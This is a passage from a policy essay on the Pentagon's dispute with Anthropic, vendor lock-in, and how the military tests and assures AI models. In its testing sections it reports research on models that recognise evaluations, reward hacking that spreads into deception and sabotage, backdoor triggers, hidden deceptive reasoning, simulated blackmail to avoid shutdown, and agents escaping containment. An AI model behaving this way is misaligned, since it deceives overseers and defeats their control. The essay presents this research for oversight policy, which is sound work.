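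Neuberger believes the government needs to know what the laboratories know about how their models fail in order to make wise decisions. A model may, for example, change its answers to suit the user. The laboratories, in turn, lack classified intelligence and do not understand the laws of war. After Google left Maven, Pentagon officials went on a "listening tour" of the technology industry that led to the department's first principles for responsible AI. Neuberger wants a permanent version of that tour.

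These views are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Scharre objects to how the government punished a refusal. Neuberger's essay does not discuss the designation or commit her to defending it. One can consistently believe that current models are unfit for autonomous weapons, that Congress should be the one to forbid them, and that the Pentagon should simply have hired another company.

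The two sides in court partly agreed on who sets the terms. Anthropic granted in its February statement that the Pentagon may choose contractors who share its vision, and Lin ruled on the same assumption. Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business. Of the many outside briefs the D.C. Circuit listed, only his supported the Pentagon.

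Shanahan and Neuberger disagree about whether a supplier may keep both the contract and its own limits. Neuberger admits that lawmaking always trails technology, but her rule leaves the choice to the Pentagon until Congress acts. Shanahan thinks it reasonable for the company to insist on its limits in the meantime. They also differ over who should ultimately write the rules. Shanahan wants government, industry and universities to work together on new governance for all frontier models, while Neuberger would let the laboratories advise but not decide.

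Neuberger's answer is better in the long term, because a private company's policy can change with its management or finances. But her answer depends on Congress passing a law, and the dispute arose because Congress had not done so.

### How hard it was to remove Claude

Thayer objects that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. This worry is greatest when no other supplier is ready. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, but Claude was then the only frontier model cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026).

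Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days from March 5, or until about September 1. Claude was harder for the Pentagon to remove because it ran inside other companies' products. During the standoff, Zvi wrote in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that the Maven Smart System relied exclusively on Claude. Central Command used the system to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A replacement had to pass security tests and evaluations by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before operational use.

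*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says it was still unclear in late October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute for Claude. It cites reports that the military was relying more on OpenAI and struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The reports of a struggle date from March, so they show that removal was hard at the start but don't show that it had failed by the fall.

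In April, while the designation was in force, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Anthropic gave the court evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it has handed it over, and the government did not rebut this. The evidence contradicts the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war. If the military loses its supplier, it keeps a working copy that gradually becomes outdated. That matters a good deal if Shanahan was right that an AI tool is useless after six months without updates.

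### What eight suppliers solve

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that on May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements to put the technology of Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection on its classified networks, and added Oracle hours later. The eight companies do different work. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, build frontier models, while Oracle mainly sells databases and cloud services and Nvidia mainly sells chips. Even so, no single company's refusal should now leave the military without a frontier model.

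The agreements do much less to reduce dependence on the software around the models. Maven now serves every combatant command and has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Officials are extending it to logistics, supply chains and budget data. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, though taxpayers funded its development. The Pentagon can now choose among several models to run inside Maven, but each new use makes Maven harder to replace. This vendor lock-in is more serious than lock-in to a model, and a dispute with Palantir would be much worse than the one with Anthropic.

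More suppliers also make it harder for any of them to insist on limits. In February, employees of OpenAI and Google wrote in an open letter that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts, but the public cannot see what else the eight companies agreed to. In July, Senator Warren's office complained to the Pentagon that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (*Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). This lack of disclosure falls short of Neuberger's own standard that a citizen who reads what is public should be able to believe the military is acting within the Constitution.

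The designation could also undercut the policy of commercial buying by discouraging companies from selling to the military. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that the designation could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. A company with a large civilian business might reasonably decide that a military contract is not worth that risk. This has not happened so far, since all eight companies made their agreements after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

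### The case for owning more of it

Toh and Mullins think the Pentagon's mistake goes back decades. In the Second World War, government planners set the terms on which industry made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly outsourced this work and gave up much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. Competition was supposed to bring costs down, but the industry consolidated and costs did not fall. With AI, they argue, the military is renting tools that shape life-and-death decisions and has little capacity to oversee them.

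They would still buy commercial technology, but they want the government to rebuild its ability to develop, maintain and oversee the key parts, above all the data that models learn from and turn into intelligence. They accept that this would be slower and more expensive at first.

In *A retired general's warning* (2026), Robert Dees, a retired Army major general, goes further. He calls for open models that the United States and its allies can control, audit and deploy "without external constraint". The government might build them itself or with trusted research institutions. He argues that Americans build their own ships and design their own weapons, and should treat AI the same way. The comparison is loose, because private contractors build most of those weapons. The government can specify and inspect a custom-built weapon, and it could demand the same power over AI without training its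 own model.

Dees, Toh and Mullins all want public control, but for nearly opposite reasons. Dees wants to free commanders from company policies, while Toh and Mullins want humans to remain accountable for the use of force. A government-owned model would end the company's veto, but it would also remove the kind of limit that Shanahan found reasonable. Unless Congress replaced that limit, the Pentagon would answer only to existing law and its own directives.

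CNAS authors have a good reply to Dees: the military's own laboratories had nothing ready for Maven in 2017, and companies have since pulled much further ahead. Marcuse would guard against dependence by using several models and clouds, which is far cheaper than matching the companies' spending.

His approach also has a weakness. In the essay CNAS published, he encourages suppliers to reconsider making separate versions of their products for the government. But the Centers for Disease Control ran into refusals because it used the commercial version of Claude, which had restrictions meant for the general public. A military that wants the same product on the same day as everyone else may get those restrictions too.

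Using several models and clouds also doesn't reduce the Pentagon's dependence on Maven, and on that point Toh and Mullins have the stronger case. The government could rent its models from whichever company is best that year and still own the data and the software that connects them. That would cost far less than a national frontier model and would protect the Pentagon where it is now most dependent.

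## What the government must be able to check and do for itself

A government that rents AI models must be able to evaluate them itself, or it will depend on what the seller tells it. Scharre raised this problem during the Anthropic dispute, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (March 4, 2026). He expects that as AI takes over more of the work, from analyzing intelligence to choosing targets, people will no longer be able to supervise all of it and will have to trust systems that are not always trustworthy. A language model might invent facts, or show an analyst only the reports that confirm his existing beliefs about the enemy. The enemy might also plant false information for the model to find.

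Scharre's main example is a much simpler machine, the Army's Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Humans were "in the loop" both times but did not understand what the system was doing, partly because of the automation. Scharre considers the resulting loss of trust even worse than the incidents. After the second one, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion, losing the use of a weapon it had already bought and deployed. The Patriot had been in service for almost two decades by then, so haste was not the cause. More testing before fielding would probably have helped only if it had involved the crews.

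Scharre still wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. He blames the delay on bureaucracy, slow acquisition and military cultures that resist change, and calls it a fallacy to blame policies or worries about ethics. He praises the January AI strategy for its focus on speed, but adds that "AI assurance processes will need to catch up". Assurance means justified confidence, based on testing and other evidence, that a system will behave as intended in use.

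In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (Foreign Policy, April 2026), Scharre wrote that the dangers go beyond autonomous weapons. General-purpose models fail in new ways, and enemies can hack or manipulate them. He expects militaries to soon use these models as agents that act on their own, in everything from maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

### Why testing the answers is not enough

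CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper published later in March, explains why assurance is harder for these models than for older software. Caleb Withers, a research associate at CNAS, wrote it with Jay Kim, an intern at the Institute for Progress, and Ethan Chiu, a student at Yale. Scharre and Shanahan gave them comments. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded the work.

In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot battery's software let an Iraqi missile through, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers can look for an error like that by tracing the rules in the program. Because a large neural network's behavior comes from as many as trillions of numbers set during training, engineers cannot check it this way and have to test it to see what it does.

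Trying out a model can mislead its testers if the model is misaligned, meaning that it does not fully pursue the objectives its developers and users intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin, and no test with the coin in its usual place could have revealed this. A military model might similarly learn a goal that matches its users' wishes until a war produces conditions nobody tested.

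A more capable model may also detect that it is being tested. In some alignment evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, up from less than 10 percent for Sonnet 4. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more. Good results may therefore show only how a model behaves when it detects signs of a test.

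This is why Withers, Kim and Chiu want buyers to know how a model was trained. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. A model can also earn rewards by cheating, for example by exploiting a loophole in the automatic checks on its code. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat this way also deceived and sabotaged in other settings. Standard safety training then made them behave well on prompts like those in the training, but not on other tasks. In a separate experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models hidden triggers for harmful behavior. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the triggers survived further safety training. A buyer might find signs of such problems in the developer's training records even if the finished model's answers don't show any.

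A purchasing rule can make a model's deception harder to detect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they write that they intend to deceive the user or get around an instruction. If the Pentagon rejected every model whose reasoning contained such statements, a developer that wanted the contract could penalize them in training until they disappeared. The model might still deceive users without writing about it, and the Pentagon would have lost its best warning of deception. It would do better to require developers to keep the reasoning readable and report what they find in it.

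The Pentagon cannot rely on the market to solve the problem either. Developers have a commercial reason to make their models reliable, but they are competing for customers and investors on visible measures of performance. Moving scarce researchers and computing power to alignment sets them back now and may benefit them only later. Outsiders can hardly judge whether a company has done enough, so customers cannot reward the company that does more. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) also counts reliable and controllable AI among the national interests that companies' commercial incentives will affect.

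*Off Target* makes eight recommendations to the government:

- Build expertise in alignment, and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian office that evaluates frontier models, include it in its work.
- Create test environments that realistically copy national security systems and operating conditions.
- Run "control" exercises that assume the model is working against its operators. Testers get the access such a model would have, to email or code for example, and look for ways to do harm undetected.
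- Pay for basic alignment research that companies are unlikely to fund.
- Develop ways for companies to prove how they trained a model without giving up their intellectual property.
- Keep the supply of frontier models diverse, and consider buying from at least two independent developers for sensitive uses, so that one model can check another.
- Use purchasing to support independent evaluators.
- Prepare to bring technical experts into government quickly, by clearing them in advance and keeping them on standby through contracts with AI developers.

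The last proposal is hard to reconcile with the others, which are meant to stop the government from relying on what developers tell it. In a crisis over one company's model, the government would borrow experts from that company or its competitors.

### Wallin on testers and operators

A year earlier, Josh Wallin of CNAS had written about test and evaluation, which is how the Pentagon checks that a system works as intended before and after it is fielded. At the launch of his report, *Safe and Effective*, he described what happened when DARPA moved its dogfighting software from the simulator to a real aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, the safety pilots on board kept switching it off, ending the test, because of the same unusual maneuvers that had excited its developers in simulation.

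Wallin therefore wants operators to work with developers from early in a program. He also wants the Pentagon to provide common, validated simulation tools and define which features of an AI system raise new assurance problems (CNAS, 2025). Contracts would require vendors to share more about their design techniques and engineering practices. The Pentagon would then have its own tools and more of the vendor's knowledge without having to build the model itself.

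Shanahan, who spoke at the same event, said that nobody tests better than the American military but that it "is not well postured yet" for software that changes every few days. He suggested training people to test AI within fighting units, since units at war could not send every update back to a central facility. Wallin worried that using one heavy process for everything would slow the Pentagon down. He thinks a personnel system should face very different tests from a weapon.

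### A new model in 30 days

In the January strategy, the Department of War (2026) made its 30-day deadline for fielding newly released models "a primary procurement criterion" for future purchases. The table shows roughly what officials could find out for themselves about a new model in the 30 days before it was due on a classified network, if their tests, simulators and staff were ready on the first day.

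| Question | What the Pentagon could check in 30 days | What it would have to take from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model good at the work? | Its answers on stored military tasks, compared with the previous version's | Whether it saw similar test questions in training |
| Will it refuse lawful requests? | Its responses to typical requests from users | Which restrictions the company trained into it |
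| Can an enemy manipulate it? | Its reaction to hostile prompts and planted false documents | Who had access to the training data and the model |
| Might it work against its users? | Whether existing controls catch a team that plays the part of a hostile model | Any cheating or deception seen in training, and whether the company penalized written reasoning |
| Will people use it well? | A short trial with one unit | Reports of problems from its other customers |

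A month is enough for a useful first look at a model, but not to learn how a unit's habits change once it trusts the model. Sometimes the Pentagon has less time. When it gets a model on the day of the public release, as with Gemini 3.5 Flash, any check before use has to happen before that release, with Google's cooperation.

The CNAS analysts would ask for different things. Scharre wants new ways to evaluate and monitor models for signs that they are working against their users, but he names no test that a model must pass. He could probably accept the 30 days if monitoring continued afterwards. Withers, Kim and Chiu would want the control exercise, a second developer's model to check the first, and evidence of how the company trained the model. That evidence would be the hardest to get in a month, because methods for proving how a model was trained without exposing trade secrets still need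 development. Wallin would first ask what the model is for, and then want operators in the trial. He would have written the vendor's disclosure requirements into the contract long before the release. Neuberger's proposal for regular exchanges with the laboratories would help fill the table's last column, but the Pentagon would still rely on what the laboratories chose to tell it.

### The case for accepting the risk

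The strategy counters that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate and sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth said such barriers now count as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

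There are good arguments for this strategy. No model is perfectly aligned, so the Pentagon would never field anything if it waited for one that was. Old models make mistakes too, and *Off Target* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic followed some badly behaved models with others that were more capable and better behaved. The strategy relies on constant field trials, with feedback from operators within days, which can expose faults that laboratory tests miss. Fast updates are also practical in at least some weapons. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) points out that the Navy has updated combat software in the middle of a deployment. And if Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, as Scharre believes, six months of testing would use up the lead.

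The evidence of danger was also limited when *Off Target* came out. In the best-known example, models in a simulated company often blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Withers, Kim and Chiu accept that critics had reason to call such scenarios unrealistic, and that models had behaved worse in experiments than in actual use. They also wrote that in 2025 models lacked the skill to escape from reasonably secure systems. But in the summer of 2026, according to Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, a later CNAS publication, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations.

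The strategy does not define alignment or estimate either risk. It treats misalignment as an ordinary defect that the next version will reduce. But if a model has learned the wrong objective, a more capable version may pursue it more effectively. Feedback from the field will not reliably reveal this, because operators report the errors they can see.

One solution is to apply Wallin's distinction between uses. The Pentagon's judgment about risk is reasonable for drafting memos or sorting personnel files, where mistakes are usually visible and someone can correct them, but not for choosing targets. For targeting, officials could keep the previous model running until the new one had passed longer tests. The strategy would make this easier because it requires program managers to build AI systems from parts they can replace separately, but its 30-day target makes no exception for weapons.

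### Fewer testers, more to test

The Pentagon had already weakened its testing before it set that target. In 2025 it cut the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in half, according to Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She judged from published results that the four commercial models the Pentagon was then buying would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems (AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*). The cut left fewer people to tell a military service that its tests were inadequate, though it did not halve the testing itself, because the office mainly oversees tests that others run. DOT&E warned in its annual report that shortfalls in test resources of all kinds compromise the Pentagon's capacity to test and field weapons.

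*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, argues that the Pentagon has expanded the power to waive checks while losing the people who could use that power wisely. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs have shrunk the acquisition workforce. Contracting officers must also judge a model's "objectivity" without a method for doing so.

Part of the shortage is a lack of good tests. The Pentagon issued guidance in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but the department lacks standard, comprehensive benchmarks for AI safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*. It can't borrow many from civilian researchers. A simple search in CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* found 54 studies from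 2022 that benchmark language models and 8,208 from 2025, but only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those dealt with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity. GAO has also urged the Pentagon to bring testers into the planning of weapons purchases, much as Wallin urged for AI. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

On paper, policy has since moved toward the CNAS analysts' position. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, it provides for independent evaluation within the national security agencies, a dedicated test range and assurance as a contract term. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the memorandum as an attempt to "build the means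 to trust" technology that the government can't build itself. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees a gap between the memorandum's words and what people believe the administration will do.

NSPM-11 also forbids companies from materially changing a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. With the 30-day target, officials must therefore keep judging new versions from several companies, each within weeks. That requires more testers, and Nguyen wants Congress to fund the talent, computing power and independent evaluation.

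Congress had already ordered some of this work. Withers, Kim and Chiu point out that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. The act also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before they buy them.

A newer proposal, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would make companies disclose more. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed it in October. It would apply, with some further conditions, to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. These companies would have to report their security measures, who has access to their models and training, and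 any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. They would have 72 hours to report a national security incident such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

This would give the Pentagon part of what the table's last column leaves to the vendor. Banks presents the bill mainly as protection against spies and thieves, while Gillibrand warns of powerful AI deployed without "commonsense guardrails". The reporting rules address Banks's concern better than Gillibrand's, because a company can report only the misbehavior it has noticed. The company would also still be vouching for itself when it signs a certificate, though the bill would make a false one riskier. The Pentagon would still need people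 who could judge whether a report was complete and whether to stop using the model. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027.
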